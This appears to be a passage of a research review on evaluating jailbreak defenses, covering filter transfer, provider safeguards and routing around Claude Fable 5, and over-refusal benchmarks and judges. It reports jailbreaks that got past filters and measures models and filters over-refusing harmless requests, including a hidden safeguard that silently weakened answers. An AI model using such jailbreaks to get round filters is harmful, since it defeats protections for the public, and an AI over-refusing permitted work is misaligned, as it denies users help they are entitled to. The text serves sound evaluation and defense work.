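Filters should transfer better, because they check the text of a request or an answer and don't rely on the model's training. The averages in Xu and colleagues' study fit this, with the filter Llama Guard showing a relative reduction of 69% on Mistral and 58% on Llama, a much smaller gap than the reminder's. Llama has had more refusal training, so its lower figure is also consistent with the filter and the model stopping some of the same attacks. The reduction varied widely between attacks, though. Against one that repeatedly rewrites the request, Llama Guard's relative reduction was 25% on Mistral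 and zero on Llama.

Luo and Han ran the most direct test of transfer to newer models. They chose three combinations of defenses based on results from older models, then tried them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a mostly different set of harmful goals. The table gives the average relative reductions.

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
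| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two input filters | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

These reductions carried over well. The two larger combinations also made the newer models refuse 7% to 8% of borderline prompts, none of which they had refused before.

This is good evidence that combinations built mainly from filters keep most of their relative effect on newer small models. It is much weaker evidence of the absolute gain, because a 92.3% reduction could be a fall from 80% to about 6% or from 5% to 0.4%. It also leaves open how well these combinations work on the strongest models. Both newer models were small and ran with reasoning turned off, and the attacks almost never worked when Luo and Han tried leading proprietary models in pilot runs. Reports should not quote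 an absolute gain measured on Vicuna as the expected gain on any of these systems.

### Holding everything else fixed

An undefended baseline can show whether a defense caused a fall in attack success. If the model, system prompt, sampling settings, goals, attack method, number of attempts and judge are the same, and only the defense differs, then a fall beyond chance variation is due to the defense.

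Coalson and Hong come close to this standard. Three of their six attacks search for a prompt that works on a particular model, and they reran the search on every version, defended or not, so the attacker had the same chance to adapt to each. They also varied parts of the defense one at a time. The defense trains the model in rounds. Each round finds a pattern of internal activity that triggers refusal, blocks it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. On Gemma2-2B, average attack success fell steadily from 54.8% before training to 1.2% after seven rounds. When they blocked only the latest pattern in each round, the final attack success rate was about five times as high. This suggests that part of the improvement comes from blocking the earlier patterns too, which a single before-and-after comparison could not have shown.

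Jaiswal and colleagues changed the test along with the defense. They tested each undefended model with 73 jailbreak prompts and the defended models with 74 prompts chosen to be longer and harder, a difference they acknowledge. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 model complied with 1 of 73 prompts (1.4%) when undefended, and with around 13% to 15% when a defense generated several answers and picked the safest. The harder prompts probably explain the increase, but the results can't separate their effect from the defense's.

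The same problem affects the apparent successes. Jaiswal and colleagues compare the defended results with undefended rates above 60% for two models, including Qwen3-1.7B. But the Qwen3-1.7B rate comes from the prompt-injection test. The model complied with 8 of the 73 jailbreak prompts, or 11%. Running the 74 harder prompts on the undefended models as well would have given a usable baseline.

Models that researchers can reach only through a provider's servers are harder to hold fixed. Luo and Han point out that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated policy violations, and a long series of jailbreak tests is likely to look like repeated violations. If the undefended runs come first and trigger the stricter filters, those filters will make the defense look more effective than it is. Alternating between defended and undefended runs would spread such a change over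 both, and repeating some of the undefended runs at the end would help reveal it.

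## The provider's default deployment as the baseline

To measure what a new defense adds for ordinary users, testers have to know which safeguards the provider already runs. Those safeguards can differ between two services that offer the same model under the same name.

### What providers add to a model

A default deployment may include some or all of these layers:

- A system prompt can tell the model how to handle sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, so developers who use the model with a different prompt don't get the fix.
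- Input and output filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, can check more than the user's message. Fable's filters also read files, web search results and the app's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.
- Account monitoring looks for misuse across many requests. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly for this purpose. An attack success rate gives no credit for monitoring that catches the attacker a day later.
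- Routing sends a flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one, instead of refusing it.

Claude Fable is Anthropic's most capable family of generally available models, and its safeguards work differently depending on where the customer uses it. The table draws on Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and its developer documentation from the launch, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The API is the interface that developers' own software uses to send requests to the model.

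| | Claude apps | Claude API | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged request | An Opus model answers, with a notice to the user | Refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback | Refusal, unless the developer's software resends the request to another model |
| Fallback by default | On, but the user can turn it off | Off | Off |
| Biology filter update of August 6, 2026 | Same day | Same day | Later |

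With the fallback turned off, the filter still runs, and a flagged request in the apps pauses the conversation. Customers also can't opt out of the 30-day retention. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some filters lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to organizations it has approved.

These differences can also affect scoring. When Fable 5 declines a request, the API returns a normal, successful response with a code that marks it as a refusal. If the filter acts before the model has written anything, the response contains no answer, so a keyword-matching judge that ignores the code could count the block as a successful attack.

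An attacker can also choose where to attack. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in a provider's app and 15% of the time through its API. Anyone who can open a developer account can use the API, so 15% is the more useful baseline for security. The app may matter more for over-refusal, because most of the harmless requests might come from there.

### Marginal gain over the default

The marginal gain of a defense is the further drop in attack success when it is added to the provider's default safeguards. The gain is smaller when the defense mostly catches attacks that the default safeguards already catch.

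Suppose the default deployment lets 20% of attacks through, and a new filter stops 80% of attacks when tested on its own. If the filter also stops 80% of the attacks that beat the default, 4% of all attacks will get past both. If it stops only 40% of them, 12% will. Multiplying the two 20% failure rates therefore gives the right answer only if the two systems' errors are independent, as in the first case.

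Let D mean that an attack succeeds against the default, and N that the new filter misses it. Then

ASR with both = P(D) × P(N | D)

Marginal gain = P(D) × (1 − P(N | D))

where P(N | D) is the probability that the new filter misses an attack, given that the attack beats the default. With independent errors, P(N | D) is simply P(N), the filter's miss rate on its own. Here is the 12% case for 100 attacks:

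| | New filter stops | New filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default stops** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Default misses** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The new filter stops 80 attacks, but the default would have stopped 72 of them anyway, so the marginal gain is 8 percentage points. You can't work out this gain from the totals alone, because they are compatible with any attack success rate against both filters together from 0%, if the new filter catches everything the default misses, to 20%, if both miss exactly the same attacks.

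Filters are likely to overlap somewhat, because developers often train them on similar collections of known jailbreaks. A subtle attack that one filter classifies as harmless may get past the next one too.

Testers can measure P(N | D) without knowing how the default works. They run the attacks against the default deployment, keep the ones that succeed, and check how many of those the new filter would have stopped. Running the filter on the saved prompts and answers avoids the selection error that comes from sending successful prompts to the model again. However, a good default leaves few attacks to test. If 1% of attacks succeed, 300 attempts leave about three, far too few to estimate a miss rate. The result also applies only to those attacks, and someone who knows about both layers would look for prompts that beat both.

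When a new filter overlaps with the default safeguards, it adds fewer refusals of harmless requests as well as less security. Suppose the default blocks 5% of harmless requests and the new filter alone blocks 3%. Adding the filter could raise the refusal rate by anything from zero, if the default already blocks all of the same requests, to 3 percentage points, if it blocks none of them. Testing the new filter on an undefended model can therefore overstate both the security and the over-refusal it would add to the default deployment.

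### An election test through the developer interface

A recent dispute about voting information shows how the choice of interface can cast doubt on a test's results. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. The NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that 14% of the October answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

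Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The concern was reasonable, since *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published that October, had listed directing people to accurate voting information as part of Anthropic's election work. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, either because the safeguards were in fact active or because they did not help much with these questions. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same days, and publishing a separate error rate for each, would show whether the interface affected the error rate.

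The same problem arose in a January 2024 test, in which about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts rated half of the answers from five AI models inaccurate. The organizers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots.

Both tests measured accuracy using ordinary questions, so their results are not evidence about jailbreaks. But a jailbreak test can go wrong in the same way. If the developer interface lacks a filter that the app has, the baseline attack success rate will be higher than the app's, and a new defense will appear to help app users more than it does.

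### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter flagged a request in the Claude apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

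That figure differs from a benign refusal rate in two ways. It includes requests that the filters were right to flag, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It also counts sessions instead of requests. If every session had 20 requests, and 5% of sessions had one flagged request, the filters would be flagging 0.25% of requests.

The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic had routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could expect to see the fallback constantly and a novelist almost never. Outside testers got very different rates depending on what they asked. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several of these rates. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports another, from a small test using multiple-choice questions from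 MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark.

| Requests sent to Fable 5 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| User sessions, Anthropic's early data | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten benchmarks | about 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| 120 harmless MMLU questions | 36% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

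The 36% block rate in the MMLU test depends on the mix of subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With more philosophy and less biology in the test, the same filters would have blocked a much smaller share of the questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks very probably came from Fable's additional filters.

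At launch, Fable also had a safeguard, invisible to users, that limited the model's help with developing other advanced AI models. According to Fortune (2026), a backlash from AI researchers and developers began within hours of the release, and Anthropic soon reversed the policy. By June 11, the company had changed the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model.

The next change came after Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless requests more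 often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gave no figure for that increase, so readers could not weigh the improvement against the added false positives.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon technique only got answers to requests within that margin. All the weaker models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the scoring rule does affect the result. The technique succeeded if a judge counts any answer the filter was supposed to block, but failed if the judge counts only help that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. Under the first rule, widening the safety margin also gives attacks more ways to count as successes.

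Later versions changed the baseline again. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities and reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Its filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better on over-refusal if the baseline is Fable 5 at launch, and worse if it is Opus 5.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development. Under such a policy, the public would never get the new model without its filters, so for most users the practical alternative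 to the filtered model is an older one.

### Whether a weaker answer counts as a refusal

This makes it harder to say what a user loses when Fable's filters send a harmless biology question to Opus. The loss is the difference in quality between the two models' answers if the baseline is an unfiltered Fable, but there is no loss if the baseline is the service available before Fable was released.

When a false alarm sends a request to Opus and Opus answers it in full, this should not count as a refusal, because the user got an answer. Any drop in quality is a loss of capability, which may be small, or zero for an easy question. If the same false alarm happens through the API with no fallback set up, the user gets no answer, and that is a refusal.

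How refusals are scored can greatly change a test result. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, scored Fable 5 two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, Fable scored 93.18%, second among the models tested. With every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and placed 94th. On the company's overall index, which contains fewer flagged subjects, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%.

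Neither GPQA score measures the capability cost. If q is the share of questions flagged, the cost of routing is

q × (accuracy of the unfiltered model on flagged questions − accuracy of the fallback model on them)

Suppose the filters flag 40% of a test's questions, and that on those questions the unfiltered model would score 95% and the fallback model 90%. Routing them to the fallback model lowers the overall score by 0.40 × 5, or 2 percentage points. Refusing them lowers it by 0.40 × 95, or 38 points. To calculate the loss from routing, testers need the unfiltered model's answers to the flagged questions. Outside researchers could not get these for Fable 5, because Mythos 5 was not publicly available.

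Comparing flagged tasks with unflagged ones is a poor substitute. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the switch may have lowered the pass rate by more or less than this 5.2-point gap.

One false alarm can also affect later requests. After a switch in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes back to Fable, which may then flag the original message again because it is still in the conversation. A test that sends each question in a new conversation would miss these effects.

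Routing raises the same problem for harmful requests. Anthropic reported that the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress in one set of cybersecurity tests. But it ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and the tests included no attempts to evade the filters. With the fallback on, the system card describes Fable 5's cybersecurity performance as similar to that of Opus 4.8. The zero-progress result therefore applies to a developer who has not set up a fallback, but an attacker using the app would still get whatever help Opus 4.8 is willing to give.

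For both kinds of request, testers could report three outcomes separately: the main model answered, the fallback model answered, or neither did. Readers could then decide how to count answers from the fallback model.

### Comparing commercial filters

The outside evidence on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 covers both missed attacks and false blocks, but the figures come from separate tests.

Fable 5 did better on missed attacks. One of Anthropic's external partners found that it complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The partner rated Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model tested, including Opus 4.8. More persistent testers had somewhat more success. In a brief initial test, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful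 behavior.

Opus 4.8 did better on false blocks, with none in the 120 MMLU questions compared with 43 for Fable 5. This result and the partner's test shouldn't be combined into a single trade-off, because they concern different filters. The partner's test was about cybersecurity, while all 43 false blocks were on biology, chemistry and medicine. Fable 5 blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but this is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate in cybersecurity because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The questions also tested textbook knowledge, whereas a working programmer would be more likely to ask for help with code.

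### Obstacles for outside researchers

Hidden safeguards are the hardest to study. If a system deliberately gives worse answers without telling the user, a tester will record no refusals and may conclude that the model is bad at the task. In an apology quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had made its AI-development safeguard invisible so that the safeguard could be narrowly targeted and cause very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around because each block gives an attacker a clue about what triggers the filter. The company therefore expected the visible version to flag more harmless requests until it could improve the filters, but users and testers can at least count visible blocks.

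Even a visible switch can be easy to miss in an automated test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators who saved only the answers could have attributed Opus's work to Fable. The MMLU test also used Claude Code but ran each question from a script. Flagged questions in that test produced an error message and no answer from Opus, so the product's name was evidently not enough to identify the default behavior.

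Providers can also change a filter without changing the model or its name. Claude Fable 5 had different safeguards on June 10, July 1 and August 7, and after the August update it had different biology filters on different cloud platforms. Anthropic announced these changes, but a provider could change a filter without telling anyone. Researchers who get a different result a month later may not be able to tell whether the first result was wrong or the system has changed. Fable 5 was also offline for part of June, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat any test of it then.

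Some testers decline to test a model at all because of data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because its secret questions would have been stored under the 30-day rule. Companies that sell jailbreak tests could worry about their unpublished attacks for the same reason.

Testers can limit these problems by recording the date, interface, software version, system prompt, fallback setting and the model that wrote each answer. They can also send a fixed set of harmless and borderline prompts at the start and end of the test. If Fable blocks 10 of 100 such prompts on Monday and 40 on Friday, the filter has probably changed, and the attack success rates from the two days weren't measured against the same baseline.

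## How over-refusal is measured

To measure over-refusal, testers choose a set of harmless requests, run them with and without the defense, judge whether each response is a refusal, and subtract the refusal rate without the defense from the rate with it to get the added refusals. The choice of requests usually matters most.

### Total and added refusals

JailbreakBench includes a small test of this kind. For each of its 100 harmful requests, Chao and colleagues added a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request is for the business model of a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart is for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. In the 2024 results, undefended Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and undefended Llama-2 refused more than 60%. None of the defenses raised these rates substantially.

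A paper that tested one of these defenses on Llama-2 could correctly report either a refusal rate above 60% or almost no increase in refusals. Llama-2's high starting rate also limits the test, because a defense can't add more than 40 percentage points when the model already refuses 60% of requests.

Chao and colleagues call the test a sanity check. They flag a new model or defense only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, so they would not flag a defense that raised Vicuna's refusal rate from 9% to 85%.

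The subtraction can also hide changes that cancel out. For example, a model given 100 requests under a new system prompt might refuse 12 that it used to answer and answer 7 that it used to refuse. The added refusals come to 5 points, even though the model changed its response to 19 requests.

### Ordinary tasks and borderline prompts

*Beyond the Prompt*, from November 2026, has the clearest comparison of ordinary and borderline requests. It tests diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The ordinary requests came from three benchmarks of science questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and the borderline ones from XSTest. The researchers sampled 180 prompts from each. These are the results for the model LLaDA-8B:

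| Defense | Average ASR | Ordinary tasks refused | XSTest refused | Added on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0.00% | 12.22% | |
| RPO (adds a learned suffix) | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% | 16.11 points |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety reminder) | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% | 8.34 points |
| ReFuse (the paper's own detector) | 3.31% | 0.74% | 15.56% | 3.34 points |

RPO adds almost twice as many refusals as Self-Reminder on XSTest and stops fewer attacks, though it looks like the least intrusive of the three defenses on ordinary tasks. Testing only on ordinary tasks would have wrongly ranked RPO above Self-Reminder.

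The added refusals also depend on the model. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, Self-Reminder barely changed the XSTest refusal rate (28.33% before, 27.49% after), while RPO raised it to 57.97%. But the researchers dropped prompts that produced invalid output or an inconclusive judgment. To get a rate of 57.97%, they must have dropped at least 42 of the 180 prompts, most likely leaving 80 refusals among 138. Depending on how a person would have judged the missing 42, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 68%. Testers should report the number of dropped prompts for each system, because a defense that often produces garbled output can get a misleading refusal rate.

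### How the request sets were made

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) removed duplicates from PHTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and FalseReject, and this table gives the number of prompts left in each.

| Set | Harmless requests | Source of the requests | Basis for calling them harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmarks | hundreds to thousands | exam questions, coding tasks | obvious from the content |
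| JailbreakBench | 100 | researchers, to match harmful requests | researchers' judgment, some borderline |
| XSTest | 250 | researchers, by hand | researchers' judgment |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, with a hard subset of 1,319 | a model rewriting harmful prompts | a vote of three models |
| PHTest | 2,027, plus 1,149 controversial | automatic generation aimed at particular models | its makers' labels, with disputed prompts kept apart |
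| FalseReject | 1,187 | adversarial questions that depend on context | its makers' labels |
| RefusalBench | 47, plus 94 riskier versions | templates filled in from protein databases | rules based on official risk lists |
| WildChat | about 1 million conversations, not all harmless | real ChatGPT users | testers must label them |
| Production traffic | up to millions a day | a provider's own users | usually no labels |

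*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 25 questions for each of ten ways in which a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as killing a Python process, and others ask about historical crimes or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues say the set has "negative predictive power", meaning that a model that refuses many of the questions has a definite weakness, but a model that answers them all may still refuse other harmless requests. They also note that users are much more likely to ask some of these questions than others.

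Some evidence from 2026 suggests that XSTest no longer predicts much about which models over-refuse. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' scores on older tests with their scores on a new, dynamic one. OR-Bench scores closely tracked scores on the new test, while XSTest scores had a weak negative rank correlation with them (−0.163). A single model's results can also depend on the test. In *aiXamine* (2026), two open-weight GPT models did well on the other over-refusal tests but poorly on OR-Bench.

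*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that only sounded harmful. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. A prompt they voted unsafe could still be included if a small model, Mistral-7B, answered it in a way the voters considered safe.

The vote accepted 96% of the prompts that experts labeled safe and 16% of those they labeled harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidates are harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts will be harmful too. The share should be higher in the hard subset, which contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. For example, suppose 180 of 10,000 accepted prompts are harmful, and 1% of the harmless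 prompts and 20% of the harmful ones are refused by at least three models. The hard subset would then contain 98 harmless prompts and 36 harmful ones, so 27% of it would be mislabeled.

The refusal rates in that example are invented, but the problem is real. *DDOR* (2026) identifies a hard-subset question about making illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used only 962 hand-filtered OR-Bench prompts. A refusal rate "on OR-Bench" could therefore be based on 80,000, about 1,300, or 962 prompts.

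Mislabeled prompts can also exaggerate the link between safety and over-refusal. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing prompts from the hard subset. A model that correctly refuses harmful prompts will also tend to refuse those mislabeled as harmless, and the test counts those refusals as mistakes. Mislabeling probably explains only part of the correlation.

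Newer prompt sets often focus on one field or one kind of use. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The target is a harmless human protein in the first version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism in the third. Across all 141 prompts, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Two-thirds of the prompts involve riskier targets, so these are not benign refusal rates. The set can help a biologist choose a model, but its rates predict little about refusals in other fields.

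*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and adds multi-turn conversations. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures over-refusal across whole tasks by AI agents, where small rates add up. If an agent wrongly refuses 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks will include at least one wrong refusal.

### Current models on the older sets

In August 2026, Jordan sent each prompt once to six commercial models, two each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and OpenAI (GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol). A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' filters separately from refusals that the models wrote.

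| Set | Written refusals, range for six models | Opus 5, written refusals | Opus 5, filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% to 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PHTest, harmless part | 1.5% to 5.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 3.0% to 10.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2% to 32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 15.2% to 45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

XSTest scores now barely differ between these models. The benchmark can still be useful for testing a defense, because if a model refuses almost nothing without the defense, its refusal rate can still rise a lot when the defense is added. Refusal rates on FalseReject still differ clearly between the models, but they may be high partly because providers don't consider some of the questions harmless.

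The results for Opus 5 show why the whole system needs testing. Anthropic reported that the model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In Jordan's results, Opus 5 also has the lowest rate of written refusals among the six models on OR-Bench's hard subset. But its filter blocked another 17.4% of those prompts, bringing the total to 23.6%, which is higher than the written refusal rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro (19.3%), GPT-5.6 Sol (9.9%) and Gemini 3 Flash (7.0%). Filters also blocked some prompts to those models, but far fewer. Across all 7,664 prompts in the study, including harmful ones, filters blocked 794 for Opus 5, 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 38 for either Gemini model.

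### Chat logs and production traffic

Borderline sets leave out most of what people ask, so their refusal rates do not estimate how often an ordinary user gets refused. The overall rate depends on how common each kind of request is:

overall rate = (share borderline × rate on borderline) + (share ordinary × rate on ordinary)

If 1% of requests are borderline and the system refuses 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it refuses about 0.3% of all requests. At a company where 30% of requests are borderline, such as a security firm, the same system would refuse about 6%.

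Public chat logs contain a more natural mix of requests. WildChat, from 2024, is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT by people who got free access in return for sharing them. These people may differ from a given product's customers. Some of their requests are also harmful, so testers have to label the sample before they can tell which refusals are mistakes. Models refuse few of the harmless requests, as Cui and colleagues found with natural prompts in general, so a precise estimate of over-refusal requires a large sample.

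A provider's own traffic is the best guide to what its users experience. Sharma and colleagues reported that their filters added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on Anthropic's production traffic, while Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for their newer system. Outside researchers can't check such figures because the requests are private. The traffic also reflects one product at one time, and it misses people who have stopped asking about subjects the system tends to refuse.

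### Judging refusals

A judge that looks for harmful content will not detect over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 correctly labels a refusal of a harmless question as safe, and so misses the mistake. The researchers instead used keyword matching on XSTest, citing a study in which keyword matching gave results close to the judgments of three human annotators. Cui and colleagues found differences of only 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points between keyword matching and GPT-4 on two models.

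Keyword matching worked less well on some of Jordan's newer models. Across the whole collection, including harmful prompts, it counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses as refusals, while the two judge models counted 20.9%. The keyword figure was higher because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, keyword matching counted 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. Röttger and colleagues found a simpler error in 2023. When a user asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the pet, and keyword matching counted the answer as a refusal.

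Subtracting the baseline refusal rate does not necessarily cancel these errors. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests, using phrases on the keyword list. A filter then blocks those same requests and another 5%, with a message that contains none of the listed phrases. The true refusal rate rises from 10% to 15%, but the measured rate falls from 10% to zero, so the filter appears to have eliminated the model's over-refusal.

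Testers also have to decide how to count partial answers. Röttger and colleagues labeled responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes responses that object to the question and then answer it. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral-7B with and without a safety-focused system prompt, which is a simple prompt-change defense. These are the refusals that each system prompt added on the 250 safe questions, calculated from the published rates:

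| Counting method | Llama 2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| People, full refusals only | 24.0 points | 8.8 points |
| People, full and partial refusals | 30.0 points | 17.2 points |
| Keyword matching | 21.6 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-4, full refusals only | 18.0 points | 9.2 points |
| GPT-4, full and partial refusals | 20.0 points | 9.6 points |

Every row uses the same responses. GPT-4 came close to the human count of full refusals added by Mistral's system prompt, but it missed most of the added partial refusals. Counting partial refusals roughly doubles the increase in refusals caused by the prompt. The prompt also cut full compliance with XSTest's 200 unsafe questions from 64% to 3.5%, so it may still have been worth using.

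An evasive answer contains no outright refusal but doesn't provide what the user asked for. The OR-Bench judge puts these in a separate category, indirect refusal. Jordan's judges counted a response as a refusal if it offered to do a different task, such as giving marketing tips instead of writing the requested fake review. They counted a differently framed answer to the same question as compliance, and had separate labels for watered-down answers and clarifying questions. One human annotator agreed with the judges on 81 of the 89 responses where the two judges agreed. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges saw a refusal where the annotator didn't, so Jordan's rates may be slightly high.

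Judges seem to agree more about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal rates were highly stable across two judges, while harmful compliance rates varied substantially.

### Requests whose harmlessness is disputed

A refusal is a mistake only if the system should have answered, and people disagree about whether it should answer some requests. Most refusal judges don't consider that question. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells its judge that the request is benign before asking whether the refusal was unwarranted. This makes the judge's task easier, but if a harmful request is mislabeled as benign, the judge will count a correct refusal as an over-refusal.

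PHTest labels controversial prompts separately from harmless ones, which shows roughly how much the disputed cases matter. In Jordan's test, Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the harmless prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 5.7% if the controversial prompts are excluded and 10.9% if they are all counted as harmless. A defense paper could report both figures, or it could have several people label the requests and give a separate refusal rate for those they disagreed on.

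The right label can also depend on the product. A general assistant might reasonably answer a question about common shoplifting methods, especially if the user runs a shop, but the operator of a children's homework app could reasonably want the app to refuse it.

### Repeated and reworded requests

A model may answer a request on one run and refuse it on another. Jordan sent each model the prompts it had refused, excluding the harmful sets, four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts now got a mixture of answers and refusals. These are rough estimates, because other ways of handling disagreements between the judges gave much higher figures. Because models vary in this way, a single run with the defense and a single run without it will differ on some requests by chance.

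Small changes of wording can change whether a model refuses a prompt. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal sets and generated five paraphrases of each, leaving a set of about 10,000 after filtering. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, then calculated a confusion score from differences in word meaning, the model's predictions and its uncertainty.

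Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had almost identical refusal rates, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.88% of Mistral's refusals had a confusion score of at least 0.75, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models can refuse equally often while differing greatly in consistency.

That gap is partly a result of the cutoff. The average scores were much closer (0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen), and the cutoff is just above Mistral's average. The scores also come from each model's own internal representations, which may not be comparable between models. The study identified refusals by keyword matching, and its similarity threshold was loose enough to admit paraphrases with a different meaning. A more direct measure would be the share of human-checked paraphrase groups in which the model answers some versions and refuses others.

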